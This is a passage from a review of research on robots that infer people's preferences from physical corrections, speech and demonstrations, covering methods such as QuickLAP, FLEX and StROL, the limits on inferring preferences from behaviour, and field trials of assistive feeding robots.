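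The researchers made all the traces themselves and have not yet run a user study. Editing a scene is easiest in their extended-reality system, where the robot and objects are virtual. In a kitchen, moving the laptop may be harder than pushing the arm. Moving an object also leaves some ambiguity. For example, moving the laptop changes its distance from the cup and the person as well as from the robot, so the robot learns that the laptop mattered but may still have to guess which of these relationships did.

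### A push and a sentence

People who push a robot can also say why. Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *QuickLAP*, a paper whose published version appeared in 2026, combine a correction with whatever the person says while making it. Their method, QuickLAP, sends the words to GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, along with a description of the scene and a list of how the push changed each feature. The model returns three things for each feature: whether the remark is relevant to it, how far its weight should move ($\mu_i$), and how confident the model is in that answer. The robot then updates each weight:

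$$\hat\theta_i^{t+1}=\hat\theta_i^t+\frac{\sigma_i^2\,\Delta\Phi_i+\mu_i}{\Lambda_i\sigma_i^2+1}$$

Here $\Delta\Phi_i$ is the change the push made to feature $i$. The variance $\sigma_i^2$ is smaller when the language model is more confident. The number $\Lambda_i$ is large for features the remark didn't concern, which keeps their weights almost unchanged.

Suppose the push raised a relevant feature by 0.5 and the language model outputs an increase of 2 in that feature's weight. With $\Lambda_i$ set to 1 and the simplest settings for the variance, the robot adds 1.98 to the weight if the model's confidence in its interpretation of the person's words is 0.9, 1.25 if it is 0.5, and 0.52 if it is 0.1. The push alone would have added 0.5, so the robot relies less on the words and more on the push as the model's confidence falls.

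Abi Nader and colleagues first tested this with a simulated person and a simulated arm that had to carry an object past an obstacle. Avoiding the obstacle usually also meant moving away from the goal. The remarks ranged from "Avoid the obstacle" to "AHH!"

| What the robot used | Error in the weights |
|---|---|
| The push alone | 0.102 |
| The push, but only for features the remark concerned | 0.100 |
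| The push and the suggested changes | 0.044 |
| The suggested changes alone | 0.043 |

In this test, adding the push to the final calculation as a separate measurement of how much each weight should change made no measurable difference, since the gap between the last two rows is smaller than the uncertainty in either. The push still helped as context for the words. The last row's name, "language alone", is misleading because the language model was also given how the push changed every feature, so it could work out what "Get away" referred to. Without that information, errors were clearly higher because the model couldn't interpret vague remarks.

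Knowing which features a remark concerned also made almost no difference by itself (second row). Nearly all of the improvement came from the size and direction of the changes the language model suggested.

The paper's abstract reports that QuickLAP reduces error by over 70%, but the reduction in the arm test was 56%. In simulated driving, it depended heavily on the scene:

| Driving scene | Error with steering alone | Error with steering and language | Reduction |
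|---|---|---|---|
| A traffic cone | 0.692 | 0.207 | 70% |
| A cone and a puddle | 0.594 | 0.076 | 87% |
| A cone, a puddle and another car | 0.450 | 0.347 | 23% |
| Several cones, puddles and cars | 0.319 | 0.206 | 35% |

Physical corrections mattered more in a test with real people. Fifteen non-experts used a steering wheel, pedals and speech to correct a simulated car after watching how it should drive. The error in the car's final behaviour was 0.58 with physical corrections alone, 0.57 with the suggested changes alone, and 0.46 with both. The combination was significantly better than either alone, and participants ranked it highest. They also found it easier to understand and more collaborative than the version that did not use their speech, though not significantly easier to use.

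The simulated person's remarks usually corresponded to one of the robot's features, whereas real participants said things like "move to the right lane", which didn't. One told the car to "stay away" from an obstacle while steering towards it. Another said "coin" instead of "cone", which the language model interpreted correctly because the scene contained a cone and no coins. Steering a car is very different from guiding a robot arm by hand, but people are probably no more precise when they talk to an arm.

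QuickLAP makes ambiguous corrections clearer, but its features are fixed in advance. If someone says "mind my laptop" to a robot whose only features are height and distance, the language model has to connect the remark to one of those or to nothing. The researchers also assume that the model's confidence is a good guide to whether it is right, and they didn't test this separately. In the example above, if the model had been 90% confident that the weight should fall by 2, the robot would have lowered it by 1.97, even though the push pointed the other way.

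### Editing the list of features

FLEX, the method in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, uses language to change the robot's features. When someone types "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", GPT-4o first checks whether the existing features cover the instruction. If they don't, it names a new feature and writes code to measure it. It then infers the broader intention and widens features to match, so that distance from the laptop becomes distance from any electronic device. Finally, it removes features that seem irrelevant, such as distance from a wooden bowl. The robot then learns the feature weights from demonstrations.

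In a simple simulated grid world, the researchers compared FLEX with a method that can only add features, one that starts with a long list and can only remove them, and a single request to GPT-4o to rewrite the whole list. A score of 1 means the best possible behaviour, and 0 the worst:

| Edit that the scene required | FLEX | Adding only | Removing only | Single request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a feature | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
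| Widen a feature | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Remove a feature | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| All three | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.78 |

The researchers also tested sequences of five corrections to a simulated arm, with different objects on the table each time. FLEX learned the right reward after one or two corrections and kept it. The other methods got worse as they accumulated irrelevant features, which give a robot more ways to misread a small number of demonstrations. However, the researchers designed these sequences to require all three kinds of edit, so the results don't show how often real households would need each one.

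Participants in the FLEX user study typed corrections towards preset goals and never touched the robot. They found FLEX better at understanding their intent. They also rated it significantly higher than the adding-only method for task performance and avoiding side effects, but not significantly higher than the removing-only method on either. To check that typed corrections could work with a real arm, the researchers later combined such corrections with demonstrations that experts had recorded on one, and FLEX again learned the intended reward.

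FLEX uses remarks to decide which features matter, but not how much they matter. If someone says "stay even further away from the laptop", the robot already has the right feature, and FLEX ignores "even further". A push would be a natural way to show how much further, but FLEX relies on demonstrations.

### Guessing what the person meant

With a language model, designers no longer have to think of every feature in advance, and a person can introduce a new one in a sentence instead of ten traces. But the system still has to guess what the sentence meant. FLEX infers that someone who protects a laptop also wants to protect phones and calculators. This is usually sensible, and it matched the preset preferences in the experiments, but it would be wrong for someone who is worried about this laptop because it is borrowed and would be annoyed if the robot took a long detour around an old calculator.

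This is still better than a fixed list, which fails for everyone whose preference isn't on it. A language model fails mainly for people with unusual preferences or reasons, but its mistakes may be harder to notice. A robot with three features can sometimes detect that none of them explains a push, while one that can write a new feature for any remark will nearly always find some explanation. Bobu and colleagues expected the same weakness in larger sets of features.

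People also don't always give their reasons. The person in the earlier example pushes an arm down because it is blocking their view of the window. If they say "I can't see out", a language model could add a feature for the view. If they say "lower, please", the robot already has a feature for height, so FLEX would probably not detect a missing feature. QuickLAP would raise the weight on carrying things low, with more confidence than from the push alone. A better language model might be more skilled than GPT-4o at guessing reasons, but it would have to guess this one without any mention of the window.

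As a safeguard, the robot could check each new feature against the push that came with the remark, much as feature-expansive learning returns to the push it couldn't explain. If the new feature doesn't make the push look more efficient, the language model probably produced the wrong feature. This would catch some errors, but "avoid this laptop" and "avoid all electronics" explain the same push equally well. To find out which the person meant, the robot would have to ask, or show the person what it plans to do when there is a phone on the table.

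## What if people do not act on their preferences in the way the robot assumes?

A robot with all the right features can still misread a push, because it must also assume how people's preferences lead them to push. A downward push on an arm carrying a cup could come from a person who wants the cup low and acts sensibly, or from one who wants it high and always does the opposite of what would help. Absurd as the second explanation sounds, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone can never rule it out.

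### Why more observation does not help

Armstrong and Mindermann use the word planner for whatever turns a person's reward function into behaviour. If $R$ is the reward function, $p$ the planner and $\pi$ the behaviour, then $p(R)=\pi$. The robot sees only $\pi$. Any reward function at all can fit, because some planner ignores the reward and pushes the cup down regardless. Every sensible explanation also has a mirror image:

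$$(-p)(-R)=p(R)=\pi$$

where $-p$ is the planner that treats each reward function as $p$ would treat its negative. The noisy-rational formula has the same symmetry. Its probabilities depend only on $\beta$ times the reward, so reversing the sign of both changes nothing. The methods described so far keep $\beta$ at zero or above, which amounts to assuming that people lean towards what they want.

A correction in a new scene can show which of two features mattered, but it can't identify the perverse person, who would push the wrong way in every scene. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the problem remains even when the robot knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. Whatever the robot does, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour gives it at least half the maximum possible regret.

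When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Turning a sensible explanation into its mirror image takes little more than two minus signs, so the two programs are about equally long. Some useless explanations are shorter still, such as "this person wants nothing and just behaves like this", which needs little beyond a record of the behaviour. A realistic explanation is longer because it has to specify which actions are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. For example, it would have to include that thinking about an irrelevant number can change what people will pay for goods, and that the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

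The claim that realistic explanations are longer is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with informal arguments. The results also depend on the programming language. Someone could design one in which the sensible explanation is a single character, but they would first have to decide which explanation was sensible.

### Which assumptions settle it

The robot therefore needs assumptions about what counts as reasonable behaviour or a plausible preference, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. People must share some of these, because they often agree that a friend has acted against the friend's own interests. Noisy rationality is one such assumption, and it excludes the perverse person. Armstrong and Mindermann consider it too strong, however, because people's errors are often systematic. A designer could instead have the robot start from noisy rationality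 and learn how people depart from it, or have the robot watch people do tasks for which it already knows the reward.

That second approach works only if the known reward is the person's own. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) point out in *Human irrationality* that experimenters face this problem too, because their way of finding out what people want might rest on a false assumption about how people behave or report their wishes.

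Looking inside a person's head would help a robot infer what they want. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want money and think, judging by the cards, that she will win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and think, judging by his confidence, that he has the better hand. Someone who could read the procedure she followed in her head could tell which explanation was right, provided they knew what its terms referred to. A robot arm can't read that procedure. It can ask the person what they want, but believing the answer is another normative assumption.

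It seems safe enough for a robot that carries cups to assume that people usually push towards what they want. Ordinary departures from the noisy-rational model cause more trouble in practice.

### When many options look alike

The experiment with routes around an obstacle tested how near-copies of a path distort a robot's predictions, but they also distort what it learns. If a demonstrated path has many neighbours that score about as well, the demonstration looks improbable even under the right objective, and the robot learns too little from it. If the path has few neighbours, perhaps because it squeezes between two obstacles, the robot learns too much from it.

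The model that Bobu and colleagues propose in *LESS is More* divides each path's weight by the number of similar paths:

$$P(\xi)\propto\frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{\sum_{\xi'}s(\xi,\xi')}$$

The similarity $s$ is highest when two paths have the same feature values and falls towards zero as those values diverge. Three identical routes on the right would therefore have the same combined weight as a single route.

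Twelve people guided a seven-joint arm carrying a coffee mug, and the researchers compared the preferences inferred with each model. A robot can't list every possible path, so it compares a demonstration with a random sample of them, and its conclusion should not depend on which sample it drew. In the task of avoiding a laptop, the new model gave more consistent conclusions than the noisy-rational one with samples of 10 to 100 paths, but there was no clear difference with 300 or more. When the researchers pooled all 12 demonstrations, the noisy-rational model was more consistent at the smallest sample size. Consistent conclusions can still be wrong, and the researchers could not check them because they had no way of knowing participants' true weights. The new model looks most useful for a robot that has seen only one demonstration from a new user.

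### Is caution a mistake or a preference?

The noisy-rational model never predicts that people will choose the option with the lower average reward more than half the time, however unreliable they are. Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, tested this with people who stacked cups beside a robot arm. A stable tower always earned 20 points. An unstable one earned 105 points if it stood but collapsed 80% of the time, so it averaged 21. Ten people practised with the robot and then built the tower with two versions of it. They chose the stable tower in 75% of trials, and most of the 50 people in an online survey chose it too.

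Kwon and colleagues explain this with prospect theory, an account of risky choices from behavioural economics. In this theory, the felt value of a gain grows more slowly than the gain, losses usually count for more than equal gains, and people give small probabilities too much weight. Suppose a gain of $R$ points feels worth $R^{0.8}$. Then 20 certain points feel worth 11.0, and a 20% chance of 105 points feels worth 8.3, so the stable tower is more attractive. Giving the 20% chance too much weight would favour the other tower, so the prediction depends on how strong each effect is.

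The robot that used the risk-aware model reached for cups that belonged in a stable tower, while the noisy-rational robot often went for the cup the person was about to take. People finished sooner with the risk-aware robot, and it travelled a shorter distance, but they preferred it only slightly (p < 0.07).

People who chose the stable tower gave up only one point on average. In the researchers' separate driving survey, when one option was much better than the other, people chose it in 93% of cases, so the noisy-rational model may do little harm when the difference between options is clear.

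The builders also may not have made a mistake, since somebody might simply like certainty. This doesn't matter for a robot that only has to predict which cup the person will pick up. But a robot that builds the tower on the person's behalf should choose the unstable tower if their caution is a bias and the stable one if it is a preference. The robot can't tell which it is from the person's choices, so this is a realistic form of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem.

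### How hard people think they are pushing

Most rules for learning from corrections treat a harder push as a request for a bigger change. *Involuntary Stabilization in Discrete-Event Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Muramatsu, Itaguchi and Katsura, 2022) measured how well people control their force. A motor pressed on the index fingers of 12 people with 1 to 10 newtons, and they tried to press back equally hard. They pressed too hard when matching weak forces and too softly when matching strong ones.

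The crossover from applying too much force to applying too little averaged 2.13 newtons but varied widely between people. According to the curve that the researchers fitted to everyone's data, a person with the average crossover would apply about 1.6 newtons when trying to match 1 newton, and about 3.5 when trying to match 8. When the target force doubles, the force they apply rises by only about 30%. Smaller experiments with the wrist and the big toe showed the same pattern.

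If people misjudge corrections in this way, a robot will learn too much from gentle pushes and too little from firm ones. The error varies with the strength of the push and with the person, so designers could not offset it by adjusting the learning rate, as they could a constant error. A rule that uses only the direction of a correction would avoid this error.

*Task Dynamics of Prior Training Influence Visual Force Estimation Ability During Teleoperation* (2020) describes the same pattern in people who control a robot remotely. One suggested cause is that a nearly straight arm feels straighter than it is, so people think they have pushed further than they have.

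Participants in these experiments were not asked to correct a moving robot arm. Someone correcting an arm can see whether it has moved far enough and keep pushing if it hasn't, which may remove much of the bias.

### What a wrong model costs

No model of people is perfect, so the usefulness of all these methods depends on how quickly a robot's conclusions get worse as its model becomes less accurate. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved one alarming and one reassuring result about this. Both concern a robot that selects the reward function under which a person's demonstrations are most probable.

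An almost perfect model of people's behaviour can still lead to badly wrong weights. However small the gap between the model and people's behaviour, there is a possible person for whom the squared error in the weights is more than half the largest possible. To prove this, Hong and colleagues invent a person who departs from the model only at the exact actions in the data. Suppose a demonstration includes a push of 9.37 newtons. For certain preferences, the invented person, unlike a real one, is vastly more likely to push with 9.37 newtons than with 9.36 or 9.38. This spike is so narrow that it hardly affects how well the model fits overall, but all the robot's evidence lies inside it.

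The reassuring result excludes such spikes:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2\le\frac{2}{c}\,D$$

Here $\tilde\theta$ is the robot's estimate of the true weights $\theta^*$, and $D$ is the average gap between the person's behaviour and the model, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which describes how much two probability distributions differ. The constant $c$ is larger when an action's probability peaks more sharply as the weights vary. A better model therefore guarantees a smaller upper limit on the error. Because the error is squared, halving this limit requires reducing $D$ to a quarter of its value.

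This result depends on log-concavity, which means that as a weight increases, an action that has started to become less likely must not become more likely again. For example, somebody who already prefers chocolate to vanilla shouldn't switch to vanilla because they have come to like chocolate even more. Hong and colleagues found that many natural biases satisfy this condition, but they also give a simple navigation task that violates it. They also assume that the data identify a unique set of weights, so the result does not cover the perverse person. The limit applies only to the weights, and a small error in them can still cause a large error in what the robot does in an unfamiliar setting.

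They then tested the idea on ten people who played Lunar Lander, a game where players steer a spacecraft onto a landing pad. A program inferred the pad's location from how people flew. Players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, which made the program's inferences less accurate when they were based on skilled flying. The error fell as the researchers mixed more real human behaviour into the program's assumptions. They had combined all ten players into one model, so the test does not show how well a robot could adapt to a single person.

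### When a bias is informative

Chan and colleagues studied larger errors in the robot's model of the person by simulating people with biases such as optimism and short-sightedness. A robot that wrongly assumed noisy rationality could do worse than if it had learned nothing. Suppose a short-sighted person takes a small reward nearby because they haven't noticed a larger one further away. The robot infers that the larger reward is worth little more to them, and it may become confident of this. In many cases, the robot only needed to assume the right kind of bias, even if it got the strength wrong. These findings are compatible with Hong and colleagues' limit, which allows large errors when the robot's model differs greatly from the person.

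When the robot's model was correct, a biased person often revealed more than a perfectly rational one. In a simulated driving task, the driver had one of four equally likely preferences, so identifying it would take 2 bits of information:

| Steps the driver planned ahead | Information gained from the driving |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00 bits |
| 5 | 0.81 bits |
| 7 | 0.01 bits |

The most far-sighted driver merged between the same two cars whatever they preferred, so the robot learned almost nothing. The short-sighted drivers left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and merged if they didn't.

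Random mistakes can be informative too. A perfectly rational person who prefers the lower path for the mug always chooses it, however weak or strong the preference. A noisy-rational person makes fewer mistakes when the choice matters more to them, so their error rate over many choices shows how strong the preference is.

The robot needs a precise model of a bias to benefit from it, though. Chan and colleagues suggest that people could even learn to act short-sightedly when teaching robots, but they tested only simulated people.

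### Learning rules for imperfect teachers

Designers can also make the learning rule more forgiving instead of modelling every bias exactly. Mehta, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *StROL*, begin with the usual update, which adds $\alpha g$ to the robot's weights after each human action. They work out when this brings the weights closer to the true ones:

$$\alpha\|g\|^2<2\,e\cdot g$$

where $e$ is the true weights minus the current estimate. The update has to point roughly the right way without overshooting too far. With a single weight whose true value is 1 and whose estimate is 0.4, any increase of less than 1.2 helps. Mehta and colleagues call the human actions that satisfy this condition the basin of attraction. If a person keeps pushing too hard, their actions may fall outside it, and the robot can swing back and forth between avoiding a pitcher and approaching it.

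StROL enlarges the basin by adding the output of a neural network to the update. Before anyone uses the robot, the designers simulate people who have various preferences and push imprecisely. They train the network so that as many of these pushes as possible improve the weights. This requires them to specify which preferences are likely and what errors people make. If people probably either want the robot to avoid a laptop or don't mind about it, the network learns to make a wide range of clumsy pushes move the weights towards one of those two preferences.

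The researchers limit the added term to the size of the original update, so it can cancel or double that update but cannot reverse it. They warn that without a limit, the network could prevent people from teaching the robot a preference that its designers had not expected.

In simulations with a robot arm, StROL led to lower regret than older rules, even when people's behaviour was noisier than in training. It did no better than the older rules when people's preferences came from outside the expected range.

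Twelve people then pushed a real robot arm to teach it three tasks, including carrying a cup to a plate while keeping it low and away from a pitcher. Mehta and colleagues compared StROL with one-at-a-time learning and with the rule that learns less from pushes its features can't explain. With StROL, people spent less time correcting the robot, regret was lower, and participants found teaching more intuitive. Some people gave up on the older rules after a few corrections, so a short correction time doesn't always mean success.

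Two of the three tasks involved preferences that the designers had built into StROL as likely, while the older rules included no such information. The main statistical comparison averages over all three tasks, so it doesn't show how large StROL's advantage was on the task with the preference that wasn't built in. The robot also showed participants the ideal motion before each task.

In this study, StROL trained with simulated people who made only random errors. Designers could also simulate systematic errors, such as pressing too hard when a light push is enough, if they had measured these errors in people using robot arms.

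### People who change along the way

Losey and colleagues acknowledge that people's objectives can change between tasks and even between days, but their model holds the weights constant. That is reasonable for a single task, such as carrying a mug. Over several weeks, however, the usual update rule would count old corrections as much as new ones, so someone who changed their mind would have to undo everything they had taught the robot.

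A robot that tracks its uncertainty can adapt even more slowly. In the simplest Kalman filter from the earlier example, with a starting variance of 1 and measurement noise of 1, the first correction moves the weight halfway to the value the correction implies, but the tenth moves it only one eleventh of the way. Engineers can let the uncertainty grow again between corrections, but this makes the estimate less stable.

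People also learn how the robot responds. Someone might push hard at first, see the arm move too far, and push gently from then on. A robot that ignored this learning could infer that they now cared less. In simulations by Hong and colleagues, demonstrators who were still learning Lunar Lander departed further from the assumed model, and the error in the inferred reward grew accordingly.

People's actions can drift without their intending it. In a second experiment by Muramatsu and colleagues, the motor repeated the force the participant had last applied, and the participant tried to match it, for 20 rounds. Forces that started far from a person's crossover point moved towards it, while those that started very close moved away. A robot that matched its force to the user's might therefore settle on a level that neither the user nor the designer had chosen.

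Some preferences may form only when people see the motion, and may depend on how they see it. In *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback* (2025), people chose between the same 25 pairs of paths for a driving robot in three interfaces, which included virtual reality and two-dimensional displays. Their choices in any two interfaces agreed only about 70% of the time. That figure alone could be explained by inconsistent choices, since someone with fixed preferences who picked the path they preferred 82% of the time would also agree with themselves about 70% of the time. But the choices also shifted in a consistent direction, with people preferring shorter, straighter paths when they used two-dimensional displays. These paths could bring the robot closer to a person. If virtual reality is the better guide to how people feel beside a real robot, a robot trained on screen-based choices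 may come too close.

The order in which people try robots may matter less. In *When Should Robots Intervene?* (2026), 32 people tried two robot systems, half in each order. Sixteen preferred the one they tried second, 13 preferred the one they tried first, and three had no preference. Neither system involved physical correction, and a study this small could miss a moderate effect.

Teaching a robot may change how people feel about it. Dennler and colleagues cite research in which people felt that fully autonomous physical assistance reduced their control, and other studies in which personalising an assistive robot improved people's opinion of it. People might therefore give a motion a high rating partly because they helped shape it. To test this, researchers could wait some weeks, then show people the motion they had taught next to a slightly different one, without telling them which was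 theirs.

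## Do laboratory findings hold for robots at work and at home?

Most people who have taught a robot arm in an experiment did so for an hour or so, in a university laboratory, with a researcher nearby. Someone who has a robot at home or at work may use it for years, share it with others, and have more pressing things to do than watch it. Each difference could upset a different part of the inference:

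| In a typical experiment | In use | What the robot could get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Students and people with technical backgrounds | Anyone, including people who can't push an arm | How people express what they want |
| About an hour of contact | Months or years | Whether a preference lasts |
| One person who watches throughout | Several people, often busy | What it means when nobody steps in |
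| A harmless task | Hot food, glass, a fork near someone's face | How bad a motion must be before someone stops it |
| A goal or cover story from the experimenter | People's own aims | Whether it has found a preference or an instruction |

### Differences that researchers have tested

The sample is the easiest of these to change. *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (2019) describes tests of a feeding robot with 9 able-bodied people and then with 8 people whose disabilities made it difficult to feed themselves. The researchers compared the two groups and concluded that the system was safe and easy to use. Their comparison was about usability, but models of how people push need one too, because someone with weak or unsteady arms may push very differently from a student with the same preference.

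How long people have used a robot matters because they treat a new machine differently from a familiar one. In a field trial published in 2004, Takayuki Kanda and colleagues put two talking robots in a Japanese primary school. Children interacted with them often in the first week and much less in the second. If adults lose interest in robot arms in the same way, they will correct them less often over time. A robot programmed to count a lack of correction as approval will then register rising approval even if its behaviour has not improved.

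Trust research has a similar gap. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025) reviews experiments on whether people trust machines that look almost human. It criticises this research for relying on questionnaires and static or hypothetical interactions, and recommends following people over several sessions as they gain, lose and regain trust.

Experimenters also exclude events that a household would have to live with. In *Trust regulation in Social Robotics* (2023), a small humanoid robot deliberately damaged the trust of 24 campus volunteers and then tried to repair it. The researchers discarded the data from ten volunteers because technical problems with the robot might have affected their trust. That makes sense in an experiment about deliberate violations, but at home people probably base much of their trust on whether the robot breaks down unexpectedly.

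Researchers could test the effect of cover stories in the laboratory. The Yale group told participants that a scripted robot was learning from them. In a follow-up, researchers could tell half the participants the truth and compare how often and how carefully each half corrected the robot.

### Would the same experiment give the same result twice?

Few researchers have repeated experiments on human-robot interaction, so it is hard to know which results would hold even in a second laboratory. *Towards Conducting Non-Trivial, Multi-Site Replication Studies of Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2024), the page for a workshop at the IEEE RO-MAN conference, describes the size of the replication problem as "yet unknown". Other fields that study human behaviour measured the size of their own replication problems by repeating the same experiments at many sites.

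A later workshop, *Best Practices for Enabling Reproducible & Replicable Studies in Human-Robot Interaction*, is preparing a project of this kind called Many Robots. Its organisers still need to choose which studies to repeat and which robots to use, recruit enough sites, and give the original researchers a reason to cooperate. Since 2020, the field's main conference has invited papers that reproduce earlier work, according to *Reproducibility in Human-Robot Interaction*. Daniel Ullman and colleagues wrote about replication in 2021, using research on trust as their case study.

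Robots make replication harder than it is in psychology. *A Systematic Review on Reproducibility in Child-Robot Interaction* (2023) lists the price of commercial robots and barriers to sharing code among the obstacles. But these can be overcome, as in *Reproducibility in Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2021), where a research assistant with no robotics experience repeated a fairly complex experiment in two laboratories on different sides of the world.

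Small samples are another reason to want replications. If 12 people each try two robots, the study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference between the robots only if the average difference is at least about 0.9 times the standard deviation of each person's difference. For an effect half that size, it would need about 40 people. Small studies that find a significant effect also tend to overestimate it.

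A second laboratory would very likely confirm that people feel better understood by Losey and colleagues' learning robot than by one with plain impedance control, because the difference in ratings was so large. The evidence for higher ratings of one-at-a-time learning is weaker, and that result might not replicate. A replication should also use a different arm, since a heavier or stiffer one would change how people push and might require a different learning rate.

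### Feeding robots outside the laboratory

Some of the most detailed evidence from everyday use comes from robots that feed people who cannot feed themselves. Amal Nanavati, who led one such project, explains in *University of Washington's assistive feeding robot gets tested outside the lab* (2025) that earlier studies stayed in the laboratory because testing one component requires controlling the rest of the meal. Those studies therefore missed the variety of real meals.

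In *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System*, Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues report a study in which six people with motor impairments each ate a meal of their choice in a cafeteria, office or conference room. Participants used their own phone or tablet to choose which piece of food a Kinova arm picked up and when it brought the food to their mouth. One of the six was a co-author who had helped to design the system.

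| Participant | Typical time per bite | Successful pick-ups | Problems the user resolved | Researcher interventions | Usability grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 min 26 s | 15 of 19 | 8 | 1 | D |
| 2 | 1 min 10 s | 24 of 37 | 2 | 10 | C |
| 3 | 1 min | 31 of 45 | 7 | 7 | F |
| 4 | 1 min 10 s | 30 of 34 | 22 | 3 | A+ |
| 5 | 1 min 15 s | 23 of 29 | 5 | 1 | B+ |
| Co-author | 1 min 41 s | 14 of 18 | 3 | 2 | A |

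Every meal had at least one problem. Users resolved 47 problems themselves, many of them pop-ups on the fourth participant's screen, and researchers stepped in 24 times. The robot was also slower than people without disabilities, who take 18 to 30 seconds per bite. Even so, most users felt more independent and more in control than when a caregiver fed them. The third participant, who gave the lowest grade, could already feed himself using his own technique and thought the robot would suit people who can't feed themselves.

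These settings were still fairly controlled, with standard lighting and little clutter. In *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service*, Kashyap, Morkute and Alves-Oliveira (2026) point out that researchers have done little work on restaurants.

### Ten meals in one man's home

The co-author then used the robot at home for five days and ate ten meals with it. The robot brought at least 80% of bites to his mouth by itself in six meals, and picked up at least 80% of bites by itself in five. He controlled the arm directly for much of the rest.

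He began every meal by checking his saved settings. He ate in bed on some days and in his wheelchair on others, so the plate, the robot and his face were rarely in the same places as before. For instance, he adjusted the arm's resting position until the arm was well clear of his computer.

This strengthens the case for learning a reward function. The saved position was one solution to a problem that changed from day to day, while his wish to protect the computer seems to have stayed the same. A robot that had learned a weight on distance from the computer could, in principle, have found a new resting position by itself. Nanavati and colleagues didn't test such a robot, which would also have needed to represent the computer.

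His way of controlling the arm could have misled a robot that learned from demonstrations. Reflections and shadows sometimes caused errors in the robot's face detection, and he did not want it to approach his eyes by itself, so he moved the fork to his mouth by remote control. This took many separate commands. To save effort, he found a resting position from which turning a single joint brought the fork to his mouth. A robot that treated this as a demonstration might infer that he liked food to arrive along that arc, when he had actually chosen it because it took one press of a button.

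The researchers' presence also changed how he ate. He said that if they had not been there, he would have taken a bite, worked for half an hour and then taken another, without feeling guilty that someone was waiting. If a robot had used the time between bites to infer how quickly he liked to eat, its estimate would have partly reflected his wish not to keep the researchers waiting. Nanavati and colleagues conclude that researchers should eventually be absent during long-term deployments.

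Some of his aims changed within the five days. He had planned to eat while working, but using the robot took too much of his attention. By the end, he had decided that meals deserved that attention. He liked using the robot more at dinner, when he had time, than at breakfast. His case shows that preferences can change faster than a robot could learn them from a few corrections a day, but he is only one person and helped to build the system, so we can't tell from it how common such changes are.

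### Forty-six kinds of request

In *FEAST*, Jenamani, Silver and colleagues (2025) showed videos of a feeding robot to 21 people who receive care and discussed with them how it should behave. The participants made 46 types of request, which often conflicted. One wanted the robot to move as fast as possible until it neared their head, while another had a breathing tube in their throat and needed to eat slowly. One wanted the robot to choose the bites during social meals, while another felt that waiting for a machine to act took away their control.

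The researchers built a system that, by their own count, could handle 36 of the 46 types, compared with 17 for the system that Nanavati and colleagues built. The comparison gives the newer robot an advantage, because its designers drew up the list before they finished the robot. Users type or dictate requests, which a language model translates into permitted changes to the robot's program.

Two of the 21 users, who were also co-authors, each ate three meals with the robot at home. Researchers had to intervene 18 times over the six meals, mostly because of faulty hardware or network problems. The first user asked the researchers eight questions during the first meal, one during the second and two during the third. The second user asked six, two and one. An hour-long experiment would mostly cover the first meal, when users found the robot most confusing.

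The users' requests depended on small details of the room. The first user's dinner companion sat directly across from the robot, so this user told it to retract after every bite. The second user's companion sat across the table, where the arm was rarely in the way. A robot that recorded only that the first user liked it to retract at social meals would retract unnecessarily when the seating changed. To avoid this, it would need a feature for whether its arm blocked the view.

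The second user also said, "I completely forgot about the robot sometimes", so leaving it alone did not always mean approval. A robot could allow for this by learning from a lack of intervention only while the person is looking at it.

Stating a request in words didn't always work the first time. When the first user asked to confirm each sip with a button, the language model also applied the change to bites and face wipes. The user found the mistake by asking the robot about its settings, and corrected it after several attempts. A robot that learns weights from pushes has no comparable way to show a user what it has inferred unless its designers add one.

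### Pushes that only stop the robot

Neither feeding robot learns preferences from physical corrections. The robot that Nanavati and colleagues built stops if the force on its fork exceeds 1 newton on the way to the user's face, or 4 newtons during most other motions. A 15-newton push would therefore end the motion, whereas an impedance-controlled arm would yield to it. This rule is sensible for a fork near someone's eyes, but it returns to the older view of contact as a disturbance in the setting where a person's preferences matter most.

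Many of the people who need an assistive robot can't push it, and have instead controlled it with a stylus, their voice, a mouth joystick or a reflective dot on the nose. The mathematics for inferring preferences from corrections could still apply, because it needs only a change to the robot's motion and a model of why the person made it. But the model of effort would have to change. For someone using a mouth joystick, a large correction may take no more effort than a small one, and any command is awkward while they are chewing.

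The field studies therefore support the premise of this research better than its methods. They show that people want different things from the same robot and value being able to change its behaviour, but they did not test whether the update rule of Bajcsy and colleagues would still learn the right weights after a month of real meals.

### Several people and one robot

The man in the home study had three caregivers, who prepared his food, refilled his plate and moved objects out of the robot's way. He expected that they would rather feed him themselves if the robot took too long to set up, and he thought that would be reasonable. His use of the robot would then reflect their patience as well as his own preference.

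If several people can push a robot's arm, the robot has to work out who is pushing. Suppose one person always raises the path and another always lowers it, so that their pushes change a weight by 0.2 in opposite directions. After an equal number of pushes from each, the weight is back where it started, as if neither person had a preference. Keeping separate weights for each person would help the robot predict their pushes, but it would not determine whose wishes the robot should follow when both are in the room.

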